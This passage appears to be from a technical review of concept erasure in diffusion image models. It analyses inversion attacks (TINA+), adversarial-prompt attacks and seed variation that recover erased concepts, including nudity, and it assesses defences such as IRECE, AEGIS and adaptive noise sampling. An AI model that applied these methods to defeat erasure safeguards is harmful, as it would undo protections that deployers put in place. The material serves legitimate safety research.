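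$$v_t=4\bar\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)\|z_0\|^2+2(1-\bar\alpha_t)^2D .$$

TINA+ expresses the difference between actual and expected energy in standard deviations and penalises only large shortfalls:

$$r_t=\frac{S_t-m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\mathrm{eng}}=\max(0,\,-r_t-10)^2 .$$

For a latent with $D=16{,}384$ entries, a clean energy of 12,000 and $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the expected energy is $6{,}000+8{,}192=14{,}192$. The variance is $12{,}000+8{,}192=20{,}192$, so the standard deviation is about 142. If the inverted latent still has an energy of 12,000, its score is $-2{,}192/142\approx-15.4$. This is 5.4 beyond the tolerance, so the penalty is about 29. The zero-noise network would give an energy of 6,000 and a score of about −58.

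The attack adds this penalty to the fixed-point error it minimises at each step. Starting from a noised picture also avoids the nearly clean steps, where the expected energy has such a small spread that tiny numerical errors would produce extreme scores. The table shows that this better starting point isn't enough, because the energy can still collapse later in the run.

Xiang and colleagues put the score into the optimisation as a penalty. They had considered using it only to reject bad trajectories afterwards, but a rejected run would still have produced a recognisable false picture. With the penalty, the random network fails visibly. On the unedited Stable Diffusion, TINA+ followed almost the same early energy path with the penalty as without it, which suggests that the penalty seldom interferes when the trajectory is already plausible.

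The results on erased models support this. TINA without the constraint recovered the tench from ESD in 70% of cases, and TINA+ still recovered it in 64%. Energy collapse therefore doesn't explain most of the recoveries from trained networks.

### What a normal energy leaves open

The control is less independent than it looks, because the team designed the penalty after seeing a random network's energy collapse and then tested it on a random network. They did not test other kinds of failure. Even for this kind, 0 successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

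A more serious limitation is that energy measures only overall scale. The clean latent in the example has an energy of 12,000, and multiplying every entry by 1.17 raises this to about 16,384, the value expected of pure noise. A seed made this way has the right energy for the noisiest step, even though it is a slightly intensified copy of the picture.

The likelihood score in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* has the same limitation, because it depends only on the seed's length. In one appendix example, the researchers generated an image from a very unlikely seed and then inverted the image. The inversion gave a seed of reasonable likelihood, although the reconstruction was poor, at 19.6 dB. A seed of typical length therefore doesn't show that the model was likely to generate the image.

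Inverted seeds keep traces of the images they came from. *SSI-DM* (2026), which proposes a better inversion method, measured correlations between neighbouring seed entries of about 0.13 for standard DDIM inversion and 0.05 for true Gaussian noise. These traces can affect the generated image. According to *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024), a seed inverted from a sketch gives a sketch-like image even when the prompt asks for a photo. An attack that appears to recover Van Gogh's style from the model might therefore be getting some of that style from the seed.

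*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (2024) argues that likelihoods are insufficient for recognising unfamiliar images. Its method, DiffPath, instead measures how fast the path between an image and noise changes position and direction. These quantities differ between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of image, so they might show whether churches are familiar to an erased model. Unlike the energy score, they would need calibration on images known to be familiar to the model and on images known to be unfamiliar.

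A random network is also a weak control because it can't remove noise. Any competent denoising network predicts noise of roughly the right size, whatever the subject, so inversion gives the latent roughly the right energy. A model trained on everything except churches would have learned to denoise walls, windows, edges and light, and would probably pass the energy test while reconstructing a church.

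### A competent model that never saw the concept

The closest published test comes from outside concept erasure. In *Discovery and Expansion of New Domains within Diffusion Models*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) used a diffusion model trained only on dogs' faces to invert 1,000 pictures of other things. The model reconstructed churches, bedrooms, human faces and galaxies about as accurately as it did dogs.

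The table gives the average error, the accuracy of a simple linear classifier at distinguishing each group's seeds from the dogs' seeds, and the seeds' average energy shortfall relative to pure noise. The last column is estimated from the reported distances and angles, using the fact that two seeds of energy $S$ at an angle $a$ have a squared distance of $2S(1-\cos a)$ between them.

| Pictures | Reconstruction error | Estimated energy shortfall | Classifier accuracy |
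|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 0.073 | 5.7% | – |
| Human faces | 0.073 | 4.4% | 97% |
| Churches | 0.074 | 4.9% | 99% |
| Bedrooms | 0.072 | 4.7% | 99% |
| Galaxies | 0.067 | 3.1% | 100% |

Four inversion methods for generators trained on human faces had errors between 0.062 and 0.092 on human faces, so the dog model did about as well as these specialised methods.

An energy test wouldn't have exposed these reconstructions. The seeds for churches had a more normal energy than the seeds for dogs, so no limit on the shortfall could accept the average dog and reject the average church. At the noisiest step in Stable Diffusion, TINA+'s tolerance allows a shortfall of about 11%, twice as much as any in the table. (In standard deviations, the dog model's seeds fall outside the tolerance, because its images have 196,608 entries and the same percentage counts for more.)

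The classifier's success shows that the seeds still differed in ways that energy can't capture. Zhu and colleagues also report faint low-level features of the original pictures in the inverted noise. Ordinary random seeds, by contrast, produced only dogs. The more fresh noise the team added during sampling when reconstructing a human face, the more the face looked like a dog. The dog model could follow a precise path to a human face, but once noise moved the latent off that path, the model pulled it towards what it had learned.

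Generating new pictures of a concept doesn't prove that the concept came from the model, either. Zhu and colleagues inverted 1,000 pictures from an unfamiliar domain into seeds, then combined these with random samples from a distribution fitted to them. A frozen model used the results to generate new images in that domain. For churches, the average FID (lower is better) across the team's models was 65, compared with 193 after ordinary fine-tuning for about 30 minutes. The 1,000 pictures supplied enough information to find new seeds.

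This experiment is an imperfect control for erasure. The dog model works directly on pixels and receives no text, while Stable Diffusion works on compressed latents. Average pixel error can also fail to capture what makes a building recognisable as a church, and the team didn't report how often a detector recognised a church. Still, given this result, a low reconstruction error is weak evidence that a model has learned a subject.

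None of the three inversion studies of erased models reports a comparison with a competent model trained without the concept. A similar comparison changed the conclusion of Jang and colleagues' study of image classifiers, because a classifier retrained without birds also appeared to have kept the concept of birds. The *UNO* experiments on image generators used retrained models to judge relearning speed, but not inversion.

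### What the missing control would show

Let $a_{\mathrm{erased}}$, $a_{\mathrm{original}}$ and $a_{\mathrm{never}}$ be an attack's success rates on the erased model, the original model and a comparable model that never learned the concept. A simple measure of what survived is

$$r=\frac{a_{\mathrm{erased}}-a_{\mathrm{never}}}{a_{\mathrm{original}}-a_{\mathrm{never}}} .$$

Suppose an attack recovers churches from the original model in 96% of cases and from the erased one in 90%. If it succeeds in 20% of cases on a model that was never trained on churches, then $r=70/76\approx0.92$, so nearly all of the gap between a model trained on churches and one that wasn't remains after erasure. If it succeeds in 84% of cases there, $r$ is only 0.5, and in a set of 50 images the erased model's result is only three images away from each of the other two. If the third rate is also 96%, $r$ is undefined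 because its denominator is zero. The attack then can't distinguish a model trained on churches from one that wasn't, so its success on the erased model isn't evidence for or against the concept having survived.

A model never trained on images of churches might still assemble one from towers, stone walls and pointed windows, especially with a detailed prompt, so the appropriate baseline isn't necessarily zero. Erasure that pushed recovery below that baseline would have to damage the model's ability to generate those parts as well. In practice, the erased model should be compared with one that learned the parts but not the concept, to see whether it does better.

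Retraining Stable Diffusion without churches would take a lot of compute, but other options would take less. One is to run TINA+ with pictures of tench on PixArt, which can't draw the fish even before erasure. For Stable Diffusion, one could use photographs of a distinctive building or product that didn't exist when its training data was collected. This test would need a detector that recognises the new object and rejects similar older ones. A third option is to train two small models on the same pictures, leaving churches out of one set, and apply the full attack to both.

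Natural gaps in what a model can draw are easier to find than to use as matched controls. PixArt may fail to draw a tench because its text encoder handles the word badly, even if its training images included the fish. If an attack then produces a tench, the image could come from what the model learned or from the attack itself. Small models trained without the concept avoid this problem, but their behaviour may not carry over to a model trained on billions of images.

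### Do similar success rates point to shared knowledge?

Xiang and colleagues attribute TINA+'s consistent results across defences to visual knowledge that all the defences left in place. But one would expect the same consistency if inversion can reconstruct almost anything on a competent network.

The differences between objects give some support to the second explanation. TINA+ did best on churches and parachutes, worse on garbage trucks and worst on tench. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, churches and parachutes were also the easiest to detect after reconstruction and tench the hardest, and the same was true of the unedited model. Much of the variation must therefore come from how hard each picture is to reconstruct or how strict the detector is about it.

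AdvUnlearn's preferred version leaves the denoising network unchanged, so the attack success rate against it gives a rough upper limit. Across the four objects, TINA+ averaged 85% against AdvUnlearn and 86% against Scissorhands, which does edit the network. Either Scissorhands removed almost nothing that the attack needs, or the attack doesn't need much knowledge of the object.

STEREO is the main exception, with an average of 73%, so TINA+ is at least somewhat sensitive to the edit. But STEREO also harms unrelated concepts, and a generally weaker network would reconstruct every picture less well. Inverting pictures of castles and buses on the same STEREO model would help test this explanation. If reconstruction worsened as much for them as for churches, general damage would explain the drop. A larger drop for churches would suggest that STEREO had removed something specific to them.

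The same check would help with interpreting the relative distance in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. EraseDiff, another defence, scored only 0.54 for nudity in the 2024 preprint, even though its seeds for nudity were several times further from normal than those for most defences. The score was low because its seeds for everyday photographs were further away still. A low ratio can therefore make an erased concept's seeds look ordinary, and the concept look well remembered, just because the edit disturbed everything else more.

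Xiang and colleagues also point to the activations, which form a separate cluster for each object although the recovered seeds don't. Differences in colour and layout between the pictures weaken this evidence, and so does the choice of models. The team took each object's activations from the model that had lost that object, so the church activations came from one network and the tench activations from another. ESD had changed each of the four networks in its own way, and their activations might form separate clusters even if all four had received the same picture.

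A better test would invert all four kinds of picture on one erased model and compare their activations. It would also include objects the model never learned. The dog model's seeds for churches and bedrooms were easy to distinguish from its seeds for dogs, so seeds can be separable even when the model has no knowledge of the subject.

### Criteria for genuine recovery

Shi and colleagues also tried random directions of the same size as SAE-Audit's. These rarely worked, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain SAE-Audit's successes. But this control doesn't rule out that the chosen direction supplied the concept, because random directions would fail in that case too.

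Several tests together can separate the two explanations better.

| Test | If the model supplies the concept | If the attack supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Same attack on a model that never learned the concept | Rarely works | Works about as often |
| Same supplied information, new prompts and seeds | Varied, complete churches | Copies, fragments or failures |
| Small random changes to the recovered seed | Other churches appear | The image breaks up or turns into something else |
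| Same attack on unrelated pictures | Shows how much general damage affects the result | Shows how well the attack reconstructs anything |

The first test is the most important. The second is convincing only when the model is given little information, because the dog model generated new churches with the help of 1,000 examples.

For inversion attacks, the third test is cheap. Mix the recovered seed $z_T$ with fresh Gaussian noise $n$,

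$$z'_T=\sqrt{1-s^2}\;z_T+s\,n,$$

so that an energy near that of pure noise stays near it. At $s=0$ this is the recovered seed, and at $s=1$ it is an ordinary random one. At $s=0.3$, the new seed still has a correlation of about 0.95 with the old one, but the noise has disturbed any precise encoding of the picture. If the erased model, with an empty prompt, keeps producing churches that differ from the target as $s$ grows, it is probably drawing on its own knowledge. Seeds for castles in the same model would show how quickly a known subject fades.

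Failure to recover a church would be harder to interpret, because an edit that steers all sampling away from churches could turn the disturbed seeds into houses even if the network had retained all its information about churches. The mixing test can therefore provide evidence that a concept survived, but it can't establish that erasure removed it.

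## Can erasure withstand changes to noise and trajectory?

A developer may want to prevent a model from producing churches again, whether or not their recovery shows that the model remembered them. Training against hostile prompts does little to stop attacks on the latent. TINA+ recovered churches from AdvUnlearn in 92% of attempts and from STEREO in 78%. Some newer defences change the starting noise used in training, and one disturbs the latent while the image forms. These defences reduce failures, but each has been tested against only a few of the known attacks.

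### Why training against prompts leaves latents open

AdvUnlearn and STEREO search for the worst prompt but train on random latents. If an erased model still draws a church from one seed in 100,000, a training run that uses 1,000 random seeds has about a 1% chance of sampling such a seed, but an attacker can use inversion to find one directly. Certified bounds that average over random noise also don't rule out these rare seeds.

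Inversion also often uses an empty prompt, and adversarial training changes the null-text prediction only as a side effect. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* describes one method, ACE, as also constraining this prediction directly so that erased concepts don't return during image editing.

### When a new seed is enough

An erased concept can return without any attack. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (September 2026) tested 200 prompts for nudity, first with one fixed seed each and then with 20 random seeds each. For prompts that produced no nudity with the fixed seed, the random seeds produced it in 7% of images for ESD, 25% for EAP (another fine-tuning method) and 55% for Forget-Me-Not.

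The fixed seeds gave a fair estimate of the average failure rate, which for ESD was 14.0% with fixed seeds and 12.8% with random ones. However, one safe image does not show that a prompt is safe. If each image from a prompt had an independent 7% chance of failing, a user who generated 20 images would have a 77% chance of getting at least one failure.

The team blames wasted training. Many random seeds already give harmless images, so updates on them achieve little. Their remedy, adaptive noise sampling, generates an image from each of $N$ seeds and has a classifier score its confidence $A_i$ that the concept is present. The erasure loss for seed $i$ then gets the weight

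$$w_i=\frac{A_i}{\frac1N\sum_j A_j+\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four seeds have church scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.4 and the weights are about 2.25, 1.25, 0.25 and 0.25. In practice, the method scores 20 seeds at each step and trains on the four with the highest weights.

The table gives results for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each pair shows the standard method, then the same method with adaptive sampling.

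| Erasure method | Failures, random seeds | Failures after passing the fixed seed | UnlearnDiffAtk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 12.8% / 5.0% | 7% / 2% | 76.4% / 23.3% |
| ACE | 12.3% / 1.5% | 4% / 0.5% | 2.8% / 2.4% |
| EAP | 28.6% / 16.0% | 25% / 10% | 21.7% / 15.6% |
| Receler | 17.3% / 8.2% | 12% / 6% | 19.1% / 11.9% |

Training and testing used different detectors, which avoids the overlap that complicates RevAm's results. Human raters also saw an improvement, but they were less impressed with Receler, still finding nudity in 22% of images after adaptive sampling.

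For objects, the main benefit was better preservation of the objects that were not erased. With Receler, recognition of the other nine objects rose from 72.5% to 79.9%, but recognition of erased churches also rose, from 0.4% to 4.4%. The results for styles need more caution because separate measurements would be unlikely to agree as closely as these do. Accuracy on other styles improved by exactly 2.12 percentage points for nine of ten erased styles with EAP, and by exactly 2.51 points for nine of ten with ESD.

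Scoring 20 candidates takes about 44 seconds per training step, and total training time for ESD rose from about 4.5 to 7.5 hours. The adversarial tests used only prompts, which came from Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk. The team claims a consistent reduction in failures but does not claim removal in the worst case.

### Searching for bad noise during training

Some of the same researchers went further in November 2026 with *Unlearning at the Starting Line*. Instead of picking the worst of several random seeds, their method searches for a bad one. It starts from random noise $z$ and follows the gradient of

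$$J(z)=R\big(G_\theta(z,c),c\big)+K(z).$$

Here $G_\theta(z,c)$ is the image that the current model makes from noise $z$ and prompt $c$, $R$ rewards images that match the prompt and look good, and $K$ keeps the noise close to an ordinary Gaussian sample. The method then applies the usual erasure loss at the noise it found, updates the model and searches for new noise.

The team tested the method on SD-Turbo and SDXL-Turbo, which can generate an image in one step. The gradient then has to pass through the denoising network only once, rather than the 50 times that 50 steps would require, so each search takes about half a second.

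The table shows how often nudity appeared in 4,000 images from SD-Turbo with random seeds. AGE is another fine-tuning method.

| Erasure method | Standard | Adaptive sampling | Noise search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGE | 9.4% | 16.8% | 7.7% |
| EAP | 7.4% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| Receler | 16.9% | 12.9% | 1.6% |
| ESD | 20.0% | 10.3% | 8.6% |
| ACE | 14.0% | 15.7% | 5.2% |

Adaptive sampling did worse here than standard training for three of the five methods. It chose from only eight candidates, and AGE and EAP had a quarter of the usual training steps. ACE had the full number but still did slightly worse.

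The team also attacked the finished models with the same noise search, keeping the prompt fixed. The search raised the average nudity score from 0.09 to 0.61 for standard ESD, and from 0.08 to 0.26 for the version trained on searched noise. Receler improved most, scoring 0.51 after the search with standard training and 0.05 with training on searched noise. This is direct evidence that the trained models resist chosen noise, but only when it is chosen by the search used in training. That search moved the noise by only about a fifth of a typical seed's length in 50 steps, while inversion can search the whole noise space and doesn't need the prompt.

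For objects, the reported average improvement of 15% makes almost no practical difference, because standard training had already reduced recognition of the erased object to 0.4% or less. No method improved by more than 0.2 percentage points. Recognition of other objects changed little for most methods, though it rose from 80.2% to 83.5% for ESD.

### Replacing part of the latent during generation

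IRECE (inference-time robustness enhancement for concept erasure), which Weng and colleagues proposed in December 2025 along with M-ErasureBench, leaves the weights alone. At one early step, it uses cross-attention to find the parts of the image that respond to the erased concept's name. With $M$ equal to 1 at those positions and 0 elsewhere, it replaces them with fresh noise $\xi$:

$$z_t^*=(1-M)\odot z_t+M\odot\xi .$$

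Sampling then continues as usual. If the latent was leading to a cat on a sofa, the sofa stays and the erased model fills in the area where the cat would have been.

IRECE reduced the concept's reproduction rate under white-box inversion with null text, the most successful attack in the benchmark, from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. Ships and birds mostly vanished, while other content replaced cats and dogs. UCE may have improved least because most of its network is unedited and can still generate a cat in a cat-shaped gap.

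These are large reductions against an attack that adversarial training did not stop, but a third to a half of the attempts still succeeded. The tests used everyday objects. A style such as Van Gogh's affects the whole picture, so the mask might have to replace nearly all of it.

An attacker who controls the sampler can also avoid the defence. In a standard 50-step run, IRECE acts at the eleventh step, so it has no effect on a latent supplied from a later step. Anyone running the code can also delete IRECE. The defence may need the original, unerased model as well, because in the main description the attention maps come from that model. A developer who published the defence in that form would have to publish the unerased model with it.

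### A better target for erasure, and slower relearning

AEGIS, which Li and colleagues released in February 2026, still defends against prompts, but it changes what the model is trained to avoid. ESD steers the model away from its prediction for one word, so related words can still produce the concept. AEGIS instead optimises an embedding whose predicted noise is close to the concept's in both the original and the current model, and steers the model away from that embedding.

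It also penalises distance from the original weights, $\theta_0$. Let $g_e$ be the gradient of the erasure loss and $g_r=\theta-\theta_0$ the gradient of the penalty. When an erasure step would move the weights further from the original, AEGIS uses

$$\hat g=g_e-\omega\,\frac{\langle g_e,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r .$$

At $\omega=1$, the new step is perpendicular to $g_r$, so the weights stay at a roughly constant distance from the original model as they move. For example, $g_e=(1,0)$ and $g_r=(-0.6,0.8)$ give $\hat g=(0.64,0.48)$, and the erasure loss falls 64% as fast as before. Training starts with $\omega=0$ so that the weights can first move away from the original model.

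The next table gives success rates for P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell, in that order, and FID on general images. The unedited model's FID is 16.7.

| Erasure method | Church: attacks | Church: FID | Van Gogh: attacks | Van Gogh: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn | 62% / 58% / 30% | 20.3 | 58% / 38% / 30% | 19.4 |
| STEREO | 42% / 28% / 18% | 20.6 | 48% / 30% / 24% | 20.4 |
| AEGIS | 28% / 6% / 8% | 19.1 | 36% / 12% / 10% | 17.3 |

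AEGIS does better than both rivals on every measure, but the comparison with AdvUnlearn is less impressive than it looks because Li and colleagues tested the version that edits the denoising network. For the preferred version, which edits the text encoder, the original AdvUnlearn paper reported that UnlearnDiffAtk had a 6% success rate on churches, the same as for AEGIS.

Tran and Woo designed their method, published in April 2026, to resist retraining. Each update mixes a little random initialisation into the weights, raises the loss on the data to forget and lowers it on the data to keep. The idea comes from an upper bound on their relearning score. For a convex loss and plain gradient descent, the score is at most the initial excess loss multiplied by the condition number, the ratio of the steepest curvature to the flattest. With a condition number of 100, a step size suited to the steepest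 direction removes only 1% of the error in the flattest direction per step.

Raising an upper bound doesn't necessarily raise the score itself, and the losses of neural networks aren't convex. On image classifiers, the method combined slow relearning with accuracy close to that of retrained models, but on Stable Diffusion it made relearning slightly faster. Tran and Woo suggest that the optimiser, Adam, may be responsible. Adam scales the step for each weight separately, which can partly make up for uneven curvature, and attackers can use Adam too.

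The main tests of these five defences cover different interventions:

| Defence | What it faced |
|---|---|
| IRECE | Inverted seeds |
| Adaptive noise sampling | Random seeds and hostile prompts |
| Training on searched noise | Random seeds and the same noise search |
| AEGIS | Hostile prompts |
| Relearning delay | Retraining |

None of these tests resumed generation from another model's latent, corrected the predicted direction as RevAm does, or changed activations as SAE-Audit does. Only IRECE was tested against inversion. Good results with random seeds are a poor guide to how the other methods would do against it, because STEREO's models almost never draw an erased object from a plain prompt, but inversion usually recovers it.

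### What robustness costs

The preprint by Lu and colleagues measures both robustness and damage to other concepts, so the two can be compared. The last two columns below show results for the most successful of four probes: a learned word, UnlearnDiffAtk, completion after ten steps by the original model, and added noise.

| Erasure method | Other concepts recognised | Highest recovery | Most successful probe |
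|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 75.0% | 71.2% | Learned word |
| RECE | 71.7% | 58.2% | Learned word |
| ESD-x | 71.3% | 65.9% | Learned word |
| ESD-u | 70.4% | 36.9% | Completion |
| Task vectors | 60.4% | 11.0% | Added noise |
| STEREO | 52.8% | 21.2% | Completion |
| Gradient ascent | 52.2% | 6.5% | UnlearnDiffAtk |

Robust erasure makes models worse at producing other concepts here, but the size of the loss varies by method. Gradient ascent reduces the highest recovery rate to 6.5%, but recognition of other concepts is 23 points lower than with UCE. ESD-u has about half of UCE's highest recovery rate and loses less than five points on other concepts. Task vectors beat STEREO on both measures, but classifier guidance recovers 30% of objects from task vectors and 6% from STEREO.

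Newer methods seem to offer a better trade-off between robust erasure and preserving other concepts, but their tests are easier. Adaptive noise sampling kept recognition of other objects between 71.5% and 79.9%, compared with 78.2% for the original model, but nobody has reported results against learned words or completion, the probes that revealed weaknesses in UCE and ESD. AEGIS has a better FID than STEREO, but FID on everyday scenes can miss damage to concepts close to the erased one, such as poorer imitations of Monet after Van Gogh is erased.

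*Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) focused on these close neighbours. The method pushes the keys and values for "Van Gogh" away from their original directions, but keeps a set share of their similarity to a general term such as "painting". If that similarity starts at 0.5 and the share is 40%, it should stay at or above 0.2. Chatthee and colleagues report a better balance than earlier methods for people, styles, and characters and brands, measured partly on 50 related people or styles that were not used in training. For nudity, it did about as well as the earlier method DUO.

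The robustness tests used UnlearnDiffAtk and Concept Inversion, which both work through the text input. The training loss also keeps the null-text prediction at the noisiest step close to the original model's. This helps protect ordinary images, but it may also help preserve the unprompted predictions that inversion uses.

### Hosted services and downloadable weights

A company that hosts a model can withhold access to its latents. *Unlearning at the Starting Line* notes that noise search is generally unavailable through services that accept only prompts. Some services let users choose a seed, which is much less dangerous than letting them submit a latent. A 32-bit seed selects one of about 4.3 billion random latents, so a user can reuse a seed that happens to work but can't use it to supply a latent obtained by inverting an image.

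The company can also run IRECE, limit the number of attempts and check every image before releasing it. If 2% of generated images show the erased concept and the filter misses 5% of those, one generated image in 1,000 will show the concept and reach a user. The real figure could be higher, because leaked images may look odd enough for the filter to miss more of them. Ordinary seed changes matter most in this setting, since any user can ask for another image. Letting users upload images brings back some of the other risks. For example, REFORGE restored parachutes in 58% of attempts against AdvUnlearn using a prepared picture and no access to the target's weights.

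A user who downloads a model's weights can remove the filter and intervene at any point. Chatthee and colleagues leave detachable erasure modules out of their comparison because anyone with the model can take them off. Edits to the weights are harder to undo, but they have to withstand every attack at once. They also protect little if the original model is already public, as with Stable Diffusion 1.4, because someone who wants an image of a church can use the original instead of attacking an erased copy.

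### Leaving the concept out of the training data

A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can instead filter the concept out of the training data. This avoids hidden knowledge if the filter catches every example, but filters miss some. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was trained on data filtered for explicit images. When Li and colleagues attacked the unedited model, P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk still produced nudity in 96% and 97% of cases, compared with 100% for version 1.4.

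According to *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, stricter filtering often means discarding vast amounts of data, which can lower image quality and introduce new biases. Some concepts are also hard to find. To remove Van Gogh's style, a developer would have to catch unlabelled copies, imitations, and photographs of rooms with his prints on the wall.

Even a perfect filter wouldn't make churches impossible to generate, since the model could still combine parts of other buildings. A user with the weights and a few photographs of churches could retrain the model or use inversion. But an attacker without such photographs would find no stored concept of a church in the model to reawaken.
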